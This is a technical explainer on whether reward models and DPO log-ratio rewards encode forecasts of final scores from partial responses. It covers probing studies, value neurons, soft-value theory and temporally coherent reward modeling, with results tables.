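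Training the probe takes many prefixes. A hidden state in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 numbers, so with only a few hundred prefixes a probe could fit any values perfectly, even random ones. One continuation per training prefix is enough, because the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is still the average over possible continuations. Only the test prefixes need many continuations each.

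The probe could appear successful by using several shortcuts instead of forecasting. One is to rely on the prompt. For one reward model, Hasanaliyev and colleagues could predict around half of the variance in average scores from the prompt alone. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of value-predicting neurons in ordinary language models, warns that a probe trained directly on final rewards can rely on fixed properties of the question. Researchers should therefore test whether the probe ranks different prefixes of responses to the same prompt, and use separate prompts for training and testing.

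Length is another shortcut a probe could use if scores depend on it. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes can recover, from a hidden state, roughly how far a model has got through its reasoning. Cutting every response after the same number of tokens removes differences in length so far, but a probe could still predict the remaining length. That is a real forecast, though a less interesting one, and researchers can exclude it by removing the effect of length from the final scores.

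The hardest shortcut to rule out is the quality of the text so far. People or a separate model could grade each prefix, and researchers could then measure how much the hidden state adds to those grades:

gain = R²(controls and hidden state) − R²(controls)

R² is the share of the variance in V that a prediction explains, and the controls are the grade and the reward model's own stop-here score. A small gain in R² could still come from aspects of quality that the independent graders missed. Matched pairs like the two half-finished math solutions would be a stronger test.

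Finally, researchers should train the same probe on the language model that the reward model was built from. Suppose the controls explain 40% of the variance in V, and adding the reward model's hidden state raises this to 60%, while adding the original language model's hidden state instead raises it to 55%. Then at least 15 of the 20 percentage points that the reward model adds were available before preference training.

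Probes worked best at the top in the two reward models where Huo and colleagues compared layers. That may not hold in mid-response, where the loss never trains the top layer's output, so researchers should try several layers. They should also compare the probe with the prefix score to see whether the score reveals the forecast. It does if it predicts V about as well as the probe does, but if it does much worse, the forecast is hidden.

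Researchers could test whether the reward model uses the forecast by removing the probe's direction from the hidden states mid-response and checking whether the final score changes. They would have to do this below the top layer, because top-layer states don't affect later tokens.

A non-exhaustive search found no study that had trained such a probe on a reward model. Among studies of reward models, Nikulkov's comes closest, but it measured the scores at intermediate tokens, not the hidden states. Park and colleagues trained a new output layer to predict measured success rates, but they used a process reward model, which had already been trained on partial solutions.

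*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) tests whether an AI agent's hidden states predict that it will fail. It cuts the agent's work after 1, 3, 5 or 10 turns and trains linear probes at four layers. It keeps all attempts at a task on the same side of the split between training and test data. It also checks the method on random noise and shuffled outcomes, where a probe should do no better than chance, and on a feature that encodes the outcome, where it should succeed. Much of this design would suit a study of reward models. These probes, however, use hidden states from the model doing the task, so they test what an agent's network encodes about its own prospects rather than what a reward model encodes about text it didn't write.

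## Could a reward model inherit a forecast from the language model it is built on?

A reward model could plausibly inherit a forecast, but the studies so far don't show that any reward model has. Language models' hidden states hold clues about how long a response will be, what it will contain and whether its answer will be right, and preference training preserves some of what a language model has learned. But these clues are about text the language model itself writes, and much of their accuracy may come from the question alone.

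### What hidden states reveal about unwritten text

*Emergent Response Planning in LLM* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained small nonlinear probes on the hidden states of language models that had read a prompt but not yet written anything. The models were four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and their base models. The probes predicted six properties of the coming response, including its length, the number of reasoning steps, which of four animals a story would introduce, and whether the answer to a medical or science question would be correct.

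All the predictions beat chance, even when the researchers trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another. The probes predicted length and reasoning steps much better for chat models than for base models, so a reward model built on a chat model might inherit more. When the base models were asked how long their own answers would be, their estimates had almost no correlation with the actual length. A model's hidden state can therefore contain a forecast that its output doesn't reflect, and this could also be true of a reward model.

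The probes for the story animal and the correctness of the answer were accurate at the start of a response, got worse in the middle and recovered near the end. The drop in the middle may be partly due to the probes themselves, because Dong and colleagues did not retrain them for each position.

The language models also always chose the most likely next token, so each prompt had exactly one response, but V averages over many possible responses. Dong and colleagues suggest averaging each property over several samples to handle this.

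Hidden states carry little information about exact words further ahead. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained linear probes to predict the token k positions later in ordinary text. Accuracy fell as k grew, and at eight tokens ahead it was no better than guessing common tokens in any of the three models. This doesn't rule out a forecast of quality, since one can predict that an essay will be long without predicting its eighth word.

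### Neurons that predict a right answer

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* looks for V itself, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers had a language model answer questions and trained a probe, a network with one hidden layer, on its hidden states. They used temporal-difference learning, which compares each prediction with the next one. Leaving out a discount very close to 1, the errors are

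error at step t = V(s_t) − V(s_{t−1})
error at the end = reward − V(s_T)

Here s_t is the text after t tokens and s_T is the complete response. Suppose the probe outputs 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6 during a response that turns out to be correct. The errors are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4, and training reduces the sum of their squares. So the final reward corrects the last prediction directly and the earlier ones through the predictions that follow them.

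The researchers then removed most of the probe's inputs, each of which is one number in the hidden state, which they call a neuron. They kept the neurons with the largest total weight in the probe and checked whether it could still separate questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong. Its accuracy hardly changed when less than 1% of the neurons remained, which is about 40 of 4,096 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers call the remaining neurons value neurons and found them in models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, on math, science, coding and instruction-following tasks.

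The predictions themselves are modest. The measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the model gets right receives a higher prediction than one it gets wrong, so guessing scores 0.5. Before the first token of the response, the average AUC over four models and two datasets was:

| Predictor | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | 0.67 |
| Length of the question | 0.62 |
| Linear probe on the whole hidden state | 0.60 |
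| Confidence the model states when asked | 0.52 |
| Probability of the first token | 0.48 |

Question length, which can be measured without access to the network, performed almost as well as the value neurons. It outperformed them on both datasets for the smallest model, Qwen3.5 0.8B. The value neurons' figures also use the best number of neurons for each case, which may slightly overstate their performance.

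On another math dataset, the AUC after the last token was mostly above 0.8. The response is complete by then, so the probe is grading it. Neither AUC measures how well the probe forecasts from a half-finished response.

### What happens without the value neurons

To test whether the value neurons affect the language model's performance, the researchers set the top 1% to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Accuracy averaged 74.6% when they set random neurons to zero instead. It was 76.4% for neurons chosen with a probe for the next token and 65.8% for neurons chosen by Wanda, a method for finding important weights.

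The damage was mostly confined to reasoning tasks. These are the results for layer 2:

| Task | Type | Normal accuracy | Without value neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

The researchers take this as preliminary evidence that the neurons are specifically related to reward. A simpler explanation is that reasoning takes more tokens, which gives the change more chances to cause an error. If the change spoils 0.3% of tokens, it ruins 59% of 300-token solutions but only 3% of ten-token answers. The researchers also warn that the value neurons may overlap with neurons that have unusually large activations, which could make them important for reasons unrelated to value.

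A more specific test is to change the supposed value signal and check whether the model's confidence changes with it. *The Value Axis* (2026) does this in Qwen3 8B. The model repeatedly edits a paragraph to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and learns after each attempt whether it succeeded. The value axis is the direction that separates the model's hidden states before it finds the rule from those after. The axis correlates with the model's confidence in other domains, and intervening on it changes that confidence. However, the axis is derived by contrasting success with earlier failure, so it may reflect how well the task has gone so far rather than how it will end.

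### Neurons that follow changes in expected reward

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* also describes "dopamine neurons", named after the brain cells that respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. These neurons track the change in V from one paragraph to the next. The researchers estimated V at each paragraph break by resampling the endings. If 30% of the endings sampled before a paragraph are correct and 80% of those sampled after it are correct, V rises by 0.5.

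They trained a second probe to predict these changes from the hidden states, again keeping only a few neurons. In one Qwen model, a single neuron's activation peaked when the solution reached a key step and dipped when the solution went wrong.

This part of the study is the most relevant to scores in mid-response, but the relationship is weak. Averaged over all layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.28, even though the researchers included only paragraphs that changed V by more than 0.3. With a threshold of 0.1, it fell to 0.15. They also rescaled each neuron by its mean and spread over the whole response, so the input for an early paragraph depends partly on later text, which a real forecast can't use.

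The predictions still helped guide a search. At each paragraph break, the language model wrote four candidates and the probe chose one. Accuracy on MATH500, averaged across three models, was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when candidates were chosen at random. On the individual models, the best alternative to the probe came within 0.9, 4.0 and 0.4 points of it.

### How much can one predict from the prompt alone?

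Any forecast from a prefix has to beat the best forecast from the prompt, because otherwise it may have learned nothing from the response. Hasanaliyev and colleagues show how strong this baseline can be. Their linear model used a prompt embedding from a separate network with under half a billion parameters, so it had no access to the reward model's hidden states. Besides the OpenAssistant reward model described earlier, they tested two others. The table shows the range of R² across the five language models that wrote the responses:

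| Reward model | All prompts | Coding prompts | Math prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 0.46 to 0.59 | 0.26 to 0.50 | 0.19 to 0.34 |
| GRM-2B | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.51 to 0.61 | −0.21 to 0.18 |
| InternLM | 0.22 to 0.44 | 0.17 to 0.36 | 0.02 to 0.12 |

A negative R² means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average. The baseline therefore varies a lot between reward models and types of prompt, and researchers need to measure it in each case.

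Some of this predictability could come from the arbitrary constant C(x) that the loss allows for each prompt. But C(x) cancels when two policies answer the same prompt:

[V_A(x) + C(x)] − [V_B(x) + C(x)] = V_A(x) − V_B(x)

Hasanaliyev and colleagues used the difference between two predicted averages to predict which language model's response would score higher. This worked about as well as classifiers trained on each pair of language models. It also helped choose between language models on a multiple-choice test where the reward was for correct answers. The prompt therefore helps predict how well a given language model will do.

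To see why the baseline matters, suppose V has a variance of 4 across a collection of prefixes, with 3 from differences between prompts and 1 from differences between prefixes of the same prompt. A perfect forecast from the prompt alone has an R² of 0.75. A probe that reads the prefixes and reaches 0.80 explains only 0.05 of the remaining 0.25, or a fifth of the variance that the response adds.

Studies of correctness suggest that hidden states often add little to such a baseline. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points over the best predictor based on the question, which was within the noise. On questions about obscure facts, they lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

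*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies partial responses that have not yet given an answer. Hidden states raised the AUC by about 0.05 over a baseline that included features of the question. In comparisons of correct and incorrect attempts at the same question, the remaining signal tracked when the attempt stated its answer. The correct attempt stated its answer later in 78% of 237 such pairs.

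Even a useful signal may not transfer to a reward model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) separates public information, which any model can get from the question, from private information, such as whether a particular model has recalled a fact. It does this by predicting one model's correctness from another model's hidden states. A reward model usually scores text written by a different model, the policy. If the reward model's base model can't recall a fact but the policy can, the base model's private information leads to the wrong forecast. The reward model and the policy sometimes start from the same language model, and the inherited forecast should work best in that case.

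### A result that fell from 95% to 65%

Probe results are also easy to overestimate. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects an earlier version of the same study. Kirin tested whether the hidden states of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking show which of two complete replies a person preferred. Ouro is a language model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token, and Kirin had not trained it as a reward model.

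| Measurement | First version | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear network comparing two replies | 95.2% | 64.7% |
| Linear probe comparing two replies | 84.5% | 61.5% |
| Linear probe labeling one reply at a time | 21.75% | 54.9% |

The nonlinear network had learned to favor whichever reply came first, and the original test always put the preferred reply first. On average, being first added 1.26 points to the score. If the content of a pair favored the wrong reply by 0.5 points, the network still output 0.76, which counted as correct. When Kirin reversed the order, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 19.2%. The corrected figure averages over both orders.

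The linear probes had a different problem. For each pair, the data contained one row with the difference between the two hidden states and another with the sign reversed. Kirin had split these rows at random, so many test rows were mirror images of training rows. If a linear probe without a constant term classifies one of them correctly, it must classify the other correctly too. For the probe that labeled single replies, many test replies had their partner in the training data with the opposite label. Because the two replies share a conversation, the probe tended to give the test reply its partner's label, which was always wrong.

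A first correction then gave too low a figure for the linear comparison, 56.5%. It cut long conversations at 384 tokens, which often removed the final replies, the only part that differs within a pair. This made the inputs identical for 615 of 8,000 test pairs. Another 34 pairs were identical to begin with, and the test counted all 649 as errors.

Studies of unfinished responses could easily repeat these mistakes. A random split would scatter the many prefixes of a single response across the training and test data. Two responses with the same opening also give identical inputs until they diverge, and a fair test should count these ties as half right.

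The corrected numbers still indicate that a language model Kirin did not train on comparisons contains some information about preference. The linear probe's 61.5% is well above the 51.8% from always choosing the longer reply. But the probe used the whole reply, so a language model's forecast of preference from half a reply would presumably be weaker.

### What survives preference training

A reward model can inherit a forecast only if the forecast survives preference training. The best evidence that inherited information can survive comes from a study of values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) extended the earlier work on one-word answers to 54 questions and ten reward models built on Llama or Gemma. On questions about the best thing, the Llama models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such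 as "success", and the Gemma models to words about relationships, such as "love". On average, the ten highest-scoring words for the Gemma models included five about relationships and none about achievement. For the Llama models, the averages were 3.67 about relationships and 2.33 about achievement.

The underlying language models differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words, even before instruction training. To check that the preference data weren't responsible, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same comparisons, settings and Bradley-Terry loss. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted.

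Training on more data, about 100,000 comparisons, largely closed the gap, but a reward model built on Qwen still differed from both of the others. Two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also still showed a large gap, perhaps because their training included a term that preserves the language model's ability to write text. Training methods therefore probably affect how much a reward model inherits. Christian and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights in their own models, which may preserve more of the language model than training the whole network does.

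A preference for "freedom" over "love" is not a forecast, and one-word answers leave almost nothing to predict. But if preference training doesn't fully remove a leaning that directly affects the scores it trains, it may be even less likely to remove a forecast that does not affect the loss. Overlap between value neurons gives some indirect support. The researchers compared a base Qwen model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning to give correct answers. When they kept 1% of the neurons, each trained version shared about 44% or 45% of its value neurons with the base model, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Neurons with unusually large activations could also explain this overlap, and reinforcement learning on correct answers differs from preference training.

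A forecast that survives preference training may still not show in the prefix score. If the smaller reward models that Nikulkov tested inherited a useful forecast, their scores mostly didn't reflect it, since their rankings at the halfway point were no better than chance.

Christian and colleagues saved their reward models every 1,000 training steps and released checkpoints, which researchers could use to test inheritance directly. They could train a probe to predict V from the original language model's hidden states partway through a response, then apply it unchanged to each checkpoint. If the probe stayed accurate and beat a forecast made from the prompt alone, the reward model would have inherited the forecast. If the probe became less accurate, retraining it on the checkpoint would show whether the information had disappeared or was only encoded along a different direction.

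## Why does a reward written as a ratio of two language models contain a forecast?

A reward written as a ratio of two language models contains a forecast because a language model's probabilities must sum to one. The probability of a prefix is the total probability of every response that begins with it, so the ratio for a prefix averages over all the ways the text could end. This average is optimistic and includes many endings that nobody has compared. In the most direct comparison, such rewards ranked half-finished responses much more accurately than ordinary reward models did, but ranked finished responses less accurately.

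### A reward made of two probabilities

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model. Developers take two copies of a language model, freeze one as the reference model and tune the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* defines the reward of a response as

reward = β · log [π(response) / π_ref(response)]

Here π and π_ref are the probabilities that the tuned model and the reference model give to the response, and β is a positive number that sets the scale. With β = 1, a response that tuning has made twice as likely has a reward of log 2, or about 0.69. DPO fits this log-ratio reward with the same Bradley-Terry loss and the same complete responses that developers use for an ordinary reward model.

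The definition comes from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model. For any reward r, the policy that does this best is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the reference model's average of exp(r/β) over all responses to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the log-ratio gives

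β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = r(x, y) − β · log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is one of the constants C(x) that cancel in every comparison.

### From finished responses to prefixes

To get the tuned model's probability for a prefix, add up its probabilities for all the responses that start with that prefix:

π(prefix) = π_ref(prefix) · E_ref[exp(final reward / β) | prefix] / Z(x)

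E_ref is the average over the continuations that the reference model would write. The same average appears in the soft value introduced earlier:

S(prefix) = β · log E_ref[exp(final reward / β) | prefix]

Taking logs and multiplying by β gives

β · log [π(prefix) / π_ref(prefix)] = S(prefix) − S(prompt)

The log-ratio partway through a response is the soft value of the text so far minus the soft value of the prompt. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same result one token at a time. When the only reward comes at the end, a token's log-ratio is the soft value after that token minus the soft value before it. PPO computes the same kind of difference from a critic, but the log-ratio gives it to developers without training a critic.

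*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024, a different team from the one that studied PPO's collapse) proves that for any two language models, however they were trained, the log-ratio of a prefix is an exact soft forecast of the log-ratio at the end. This holds even if neither model was trained on comparisons, so the result guarantees only that the forecast agrees with the model's own final rewards, which may have nothing to do with what people like.

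### In what sense the forecast is optimistic

The exponential in the soft value gives high rewards much more weight than low ones. In the tree with two equally likely endings worth 3 and −1, and with β = 1,

S = log(½ · e³ + ½ · e⁻¹) = 2.33

while the plain average is 1. The ideal tuned model picks the better ending with probability 0.982, so its average reward is 2.93. Its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.60, and 2.93 − 0.60 = 2.33. The soft value is therefore the average reward when the tuned model finishes the text, minus the penalty for departing from the reference model. It is 1.33 too high as a forecast of what the reference model will achieve and 0.60 too low for the tuned model.

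Suppose the reference model first writes one of two equally likely openings, as in the earlier example. The good ending follows the promising opening three times in four and the weak opening one time in four.

| Text so far | Plain average | Soft value | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 1 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Promising opening | 2 | 2.72 | 0.39 |
| Weak opening | 0 | 1.67 | −0.66 |
| Good ending | 3 | 3 | 0.67 |
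| Bad ending | −1 | −1 | −3.33 |

The log-ratio ranks the openings correctly, but the gap between them is about half as wide as with the plain average, because the weak opening can still lead to the good ending. The log-ratio can also rank prefixes differently from the plain average. For example, a prefix whose endings all score 2 has a soft value of 2, but the log-ratio ranks it below a prefix that is equally likely to end with a score of 3 or −1, whose plain average is only 1.

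How optimistic the soft value is depends on β. Yuan and colleagues prove that it approaches the plain average as β grows and the value of the best possible ending as β shrinks. In the tree, it is 1.20 when β is 10 and 2.93 when β is 0.1. Yuan's team and Nikulkov both set β to 0.05. At that setting, if the reference model writes an ending worth 3 once in a million times and every other ending is worth −1, the soft value of the prefix is still 2.31.

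Yuan and colleagues consider it an advantage that the soft value lies between the average and the maximum. Developers often label a step by sampling continuations. Yuan and colleagues argue that the share of successes tends to underestimate the step's value, while labeling by whether at least one continuation succeeds overestimates it. But V is the plain average, and the soft value is never below it. A soft value near the maximum would be a poor forecast of what the reference model will write next.

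### Why prefix scores are not arbitrary in the ideal case

Rashid and colleagues proved that an ordinary reward model trained on complete responses can give a prefix any score. A log-ratio reward does not have this freedom if the comparisons determine the reward of every possible response, up to a constant for each prompt. The formula for the best policy then fixes the probability of every response, because the constant cancels when we divide by Z. The probability of a prefix is the sum of the probabilities of all responses that begin with it, and dividing it by the probability of the prefix one token shorter gives the probability of the last token. The soft value of every prefix is also determined, up to the same constant.

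A prefix's score can't be arbitrary if the scores of the finished responses are fixed. With β = 1, raising the prefix's log-ratio by 1 without changing the score of any finished response would mean dividing the probability of every continuation by e. The probabilities of all the continuations would then add up to about 0.37 instead of the required 1.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that even under this constraint, a log-ratio reward can represent any preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model. The constraint only fixes how a response's reward is divided among its tokens, by requiring each token's share to be the change in soft value.

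One has to read these values from the ratio, though, not from the tuned model's raw outputs, called logits. The model turns logits into next-token probabilities, and adding the same number to every logit at one position leaves those probabilities unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues describe the logits as forecasts of future reward, but they acknowledge that this arbitrary number can make the forecasts jump from one token to the next.

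### What finite data leave open

Real datasets contain only a few of the possible responses to each prompt. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that, with such data, training constrains only the total log-ratio of each response in the dataset. Many ways of dividing that total among the tokens fit equally well, so training only weakly determines the values of individual prefixes.

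The requirement that probabilities sum to one doesn't solve this. Let β be 1, and take a chosen response of three tokens, each with a probability of 0.04 under the reference model. Two tuned models can both give this response a reward of 3:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the three tokens | 0.11, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.04, 0.04, 0.80 |
| Log-ratio after two tokens | 2 | 0 |
| Reward of the chosen response | 3 | 3 |
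| Reward of the other endings | 1.93 | −1.59 |

In the last row, the third token is different and the other tokens keep their relative probabilities. Each model's log-ratio after two tokens is an exact soft forecast of its own final rewards. The forecasts differ because the models give different rewards to the other endings, which nobody compared. An ordinary reward model can score a prefix wrongly even if every final score is right, but with a log-ratio reward, a wrong prefix score means that some final rewards are wrong too, usually for responses outside the data.

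Yuan and colleagues' experiments provide evidence that this happens. DPO reduced the share of MATH500 problems that their language model solved from 45.2% to 25.8%, even though the same log-ratios were good at choosing between other models' solutions. If the log-ratios had rewarded correct solutions across all possible responses, tuning should have made the model better at math. Tuning must have raised the probability of many wrong solutions, which means that the log-ratios gave those solutions high rewards.

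Rafailov and colleagues describe a related effect in which the log-ratios of chosen and rejected responses often both fall during DPO training. They show that when the reference model has first learned to imitate the chosen responses, the average log-ratio of text written by the reference model is −β times a KL divergence, so it must fall as the two models diverge. The lost probability goes to responses outside the dataset, whose quality nobody has checked.

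How the reward is divided among tokens also changes during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) compared the fifth of tokens with the largest log-ratios, positive or negative, at different points in a DPO run. These tokens overlapped only to a limited extent with the final model's top fifth, although the overall ranking of tokens became more similar over time. This fits the objection, but some change is normal in any model that is still learning.

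However, Yuan and colleagues found no gain from adding labels for individual steps, which should have helped if labels for whole solutions left the steps badly underdetermined. They caution that their step labels were noisy and that a better training method might have made more use of them.

### Rankings halfway through a response

Nikulkov trained log-ratio models with DPO on the same comparisons as the ordinary reward models described earlier and measured both kinds halfway through and at the end of each response.

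| Starting model | Log-ratio, halfway | Ordinary, halfway | Log-ratio, end | Ordinary, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 73.6% | 48.0% | 78.2% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.3% | 52.3% | 79.8% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0% | 50.4% | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 77.8% | 52.0% | 83.0% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8% | 51.1% | 84.4% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 79.7% | 60.1% | 83.4% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 78.3% | 60.1% | 82.6% | 93.5% |

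The log-ratio models were 18 to 29 points more accurate halfway through, even though they were not trained on prefixes. How a developer defines the reward can therefore change prefix scores substantially, even when the loss and the data stay the same.

High accuracy halfway through doesn't require foresight, however. A log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so its halfway value is the first half's contribution to the total. If the two halves contributed equally and independently to the gap between two responses, and the gaps followed a bell curve, a model that is 83% accurate at the end would be 75% accurate halfway through. The four models that were about 83% accurate at the end were 78% to 80% accurate halfway through. The halves of a response usually share strengths, weaknesses and style, which could easily account for the extra 3 to 5 points.

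The log-ratios also fail as plain forecasts of their own final values. On average, a plain forecast's squared error equals the sum of its squared changes still to come. In the six Qwen3 models, the mean squared change from one token to the next rounds to 0.00, so it is below 0.005. Even in responses of the maximum length, 1,024 tokens, evenly spread changes of that size would produce a mean squared distance from the final value of at most about 2.6. The actual mean squared distances were 4.8 to 14.7, so much of the change must be steady drift rather than a response to new information in the text.

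We should expect a soft value to drift somewhat. In the tree, the log-ratio starts at 0 and ends at an average of −1.33 when the reference model writes the text, but at 0.60 when the tuned model does. Most of Nikulkov's test responses came from neither model, so we can't tell from theory which way their log-ratios should drift.

At the end of the response, the log-ratio models were 6 to 11 points less accurate than the ordinary ones, and they stopped improving beyond 4 billion parameters. On RewardBench 2, the log-ratio model built on Qwen3 0.6B scored 35.5 and the ordinary one scored 22.4, but with Qwen3 32B the log-ratio model scored 52.0 and the ordinary one scored 73.4. Part of the gap may come from the training setup, because Nikulkov used different software for the log-ratio models and a learning rate 20 times lower.

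Razin and colleagues offer a more fundamental explanation. When training raises the log-ratio of one response, the effect on another response depends partly on a factor for each pair of tokens, one from each response. This factor lies between −2 and 2, and it is higher by 1 when the two tokens are identical. A response that repeats the wording of a chosen one therefore gains more than a paraphrase does. In an ordinary reward model, the effect depends only on how similar the hidden states are, and these can be close for two paraphrases. If log-ratio rewards depend more on exact wording, they and their forecasts should be less reliable on new responses.

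### Assigning credit within a response

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether log-ratios identify the part of a response that makes it bad. In a summary of a Reddit post about a job interview, they changed the salary offer from 38k to 250k and the "entry level" position to a "management" one. The log-ratios changed at both errors but hardly at all at the other tokens. This is a single example, and a grader that scored only the text so far would also find the errors, since they are already in the text at those tokens.

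Rafailov and colleagues also used the tuned model's probabilities to guide a beam search, which writes several versions of a text in parallel and keeps the most probable prefixes. Under the ideal DPO solution, choosing prefixes by the tuned model's probability is equivalent to choosing them by reward and soft value together. With five versions, GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the human-chosen ones 10 to 15 percentage points more often. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and GPT-4 preferred them less often, which Rafailov and colleagues interpret as a sign that the search was exploiting errors in the reward. Beam search can also help language models without preference training, so the forecast may not account for all of the gain.

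### Results on math solutions

Yuan and colleagues trained log-ratio models on about 33,000 math problems with eight solutions each, labeled only by whether the final answer was right. They used the models to pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions from three language models, scoring each solution by its worst step. The DPO version averaged 50.4% correct, and a version trained directly on right and wrong answers averaged 48.4%. A process reward model that they trained on labels from sampled continuations averaged 47.8%, and developing it took about 39 times as much compute as the version trained directly on right and wrong answers.

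The ratio may contribute little to the method's success. Without any selection, the three language models got 39.1% right on average. Choosing solutions by the untuned reference model's probabilities alone raised accuracy to 45.8%, achieving more than half of DPO's gain. Leaving the reference model out of the DPO reward also did not make the results worse. This is mathematically equivalent to using a reference model that gives every token equal probability, so the soft value becomes a forecast for continuations that are almost all gibberish. That forecast is still exact, but it can hardly explain why the method works.

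ProcessBench is a more direct test of scores within a solution. A model has to find the first wrong step in a math solution or recognize that there is none. Its F1 score, out of 100, combines its accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. Nikulkov reports these averages over four sets of problems:

| Model | Labels used in training | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio, DPO, 8B | final answers | 43.2 |
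| Log-ratio, right or wrong answers, 8B | final answers | 42.8 |
| RLHFlow, Mistral data, 8B | individual steps | 28.4 |
| Skywork, 7B | individual steps | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | individual steps | 73.5 |

Yuan and colleagues trained the two log-ratio models without any step labels. The models matched or beat some process reward models but were far behind the best one of similar size. The DPO model scored 72.1 on grade-school problems and only 26.7 on the hardest set. The first score is somewhat inflated because Nikulkov used the grade-school problems to choose the cutoff for counting a step as wrong.

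Gao and colleagues found support for their objection when they trained smaller log-ratio models. These models were competitive at choosing among finished solutions in the format they had trained on, but often weak on ProcessBench, where the solutions look different. The DPO model built on Qwen3 0.6B scored 27.8. A log-ratio model trained on every prefix did better on average with all four of the language models they started from.

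Gao and colleagues got the 27.8 by scoring each step by its own log-ratio, and only 23.2 by using the log-ratio of the whole text up to that step. Scoring each step by its own log-ratio is reasonable for finding errors, since it measures how much the step changes the soft value. But a perfect forecast could still score badly on ProcessBench, because a wrong step that the policy usually corrects may hardly lower V, while a correct step that leads into a difficult calculation may lower it a lot.

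## Can a reward model be trained to forecast, and what does success show?

Developers can train a reward model to forecast, at least approximately, by penalizing differences between its scores for unfinished responses and its score for the finished one. In the largest models tested, this raises accuracy halfway through a response to almost 89% and hardly changes accuracy at the end. A network can therefore learn to use the information in half a response, but ordinary reward models may not forecast without this training, and much of the accuracy could come from grading the first half well.

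### How temporally coherent reward modeling works

Nikulkov calls the method temporally coherent reward modeling. It keeps the Bradley-Terry loss and adds two penalties for each response:

lookahead penalty = Σ [r(prefix) − r(finished response)]²
smoothness penalty = Σ [r(prefix) − r(prefix plus the next token)]²

Both sums run over all prefixes of the response. Training then minimizes

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + 0.01 × lookahead penalties + 0.1 × smoothness penalties

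In each bracket, training treats the later score as a fixed target, so the penalty moves the earlier score toward the later one. The method needs no new labels or changes to the network's design.

The lookahead penalty leads to V because the average is the prediction with the smallest expected squared error. In the tree with two equally likely endings worth 3 and −1, a prefix score of v has an expected penalty of

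½(v − 3)² + ½(v + 1)² = (v − 1)² + 4

This is lowest at v = 1, the value of the prefix. The remaining 4 is uncertainty that no prefix score can remove.

The smoothness penalty reaches the same result by working backwards from the endings. In the tree with a promising and a weak opening, the score after each opening moves toward the average of its endings, which is 2 for the promising opening and 0 for the weak one. The score before the opening then moves toward the average of those two, which is 1. Training has to hold the later score fixed as the target, because if it could move both scores, each would settle halfway between the previous score and the expected next one, and so would partly reflect the past.

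These are the two standard ways to train a value function. The lookahead penalty matches Monte Carlo learning, which compares every prediction with the final reward, and the smoothness penalty matches temporal-difference learning. Unlike an ordinary critic, which learns from an external reward, this model has its own final score as its target, and that score changes during training.

Real data rarely contain the same prefix with several endings, but the network can still learn an average because it gives similar scores to similar prefixes, and those prefixes have different endings.

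### Rankings after the new training

Nikulkov trained these models on the same comparisons as the ordinary reward models, which mostly ranked half-finished responses at chance level. The table gives the change from the ordinary model in parentheses:

| Starting model | Middle-token accuracy | Accuracy at the end | Mean squared jump between neighboring tokens | Mean squared distance from the final score |
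|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63.5% | 84.2% (+0.3) | 0.64 | 2.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 57.6% | 86.5% (0.0) | 0.67 | 3.19 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.1% | 89.7% (−0.6) | 0.26 | 1.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.3% | 90.4% (+0.1) | 0.23 | 2.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.7% | 92.5% (−0.1) | 0.06 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3 14B | 88.7% | 93.6% (+0.4) | 0.02 | 0.85 |
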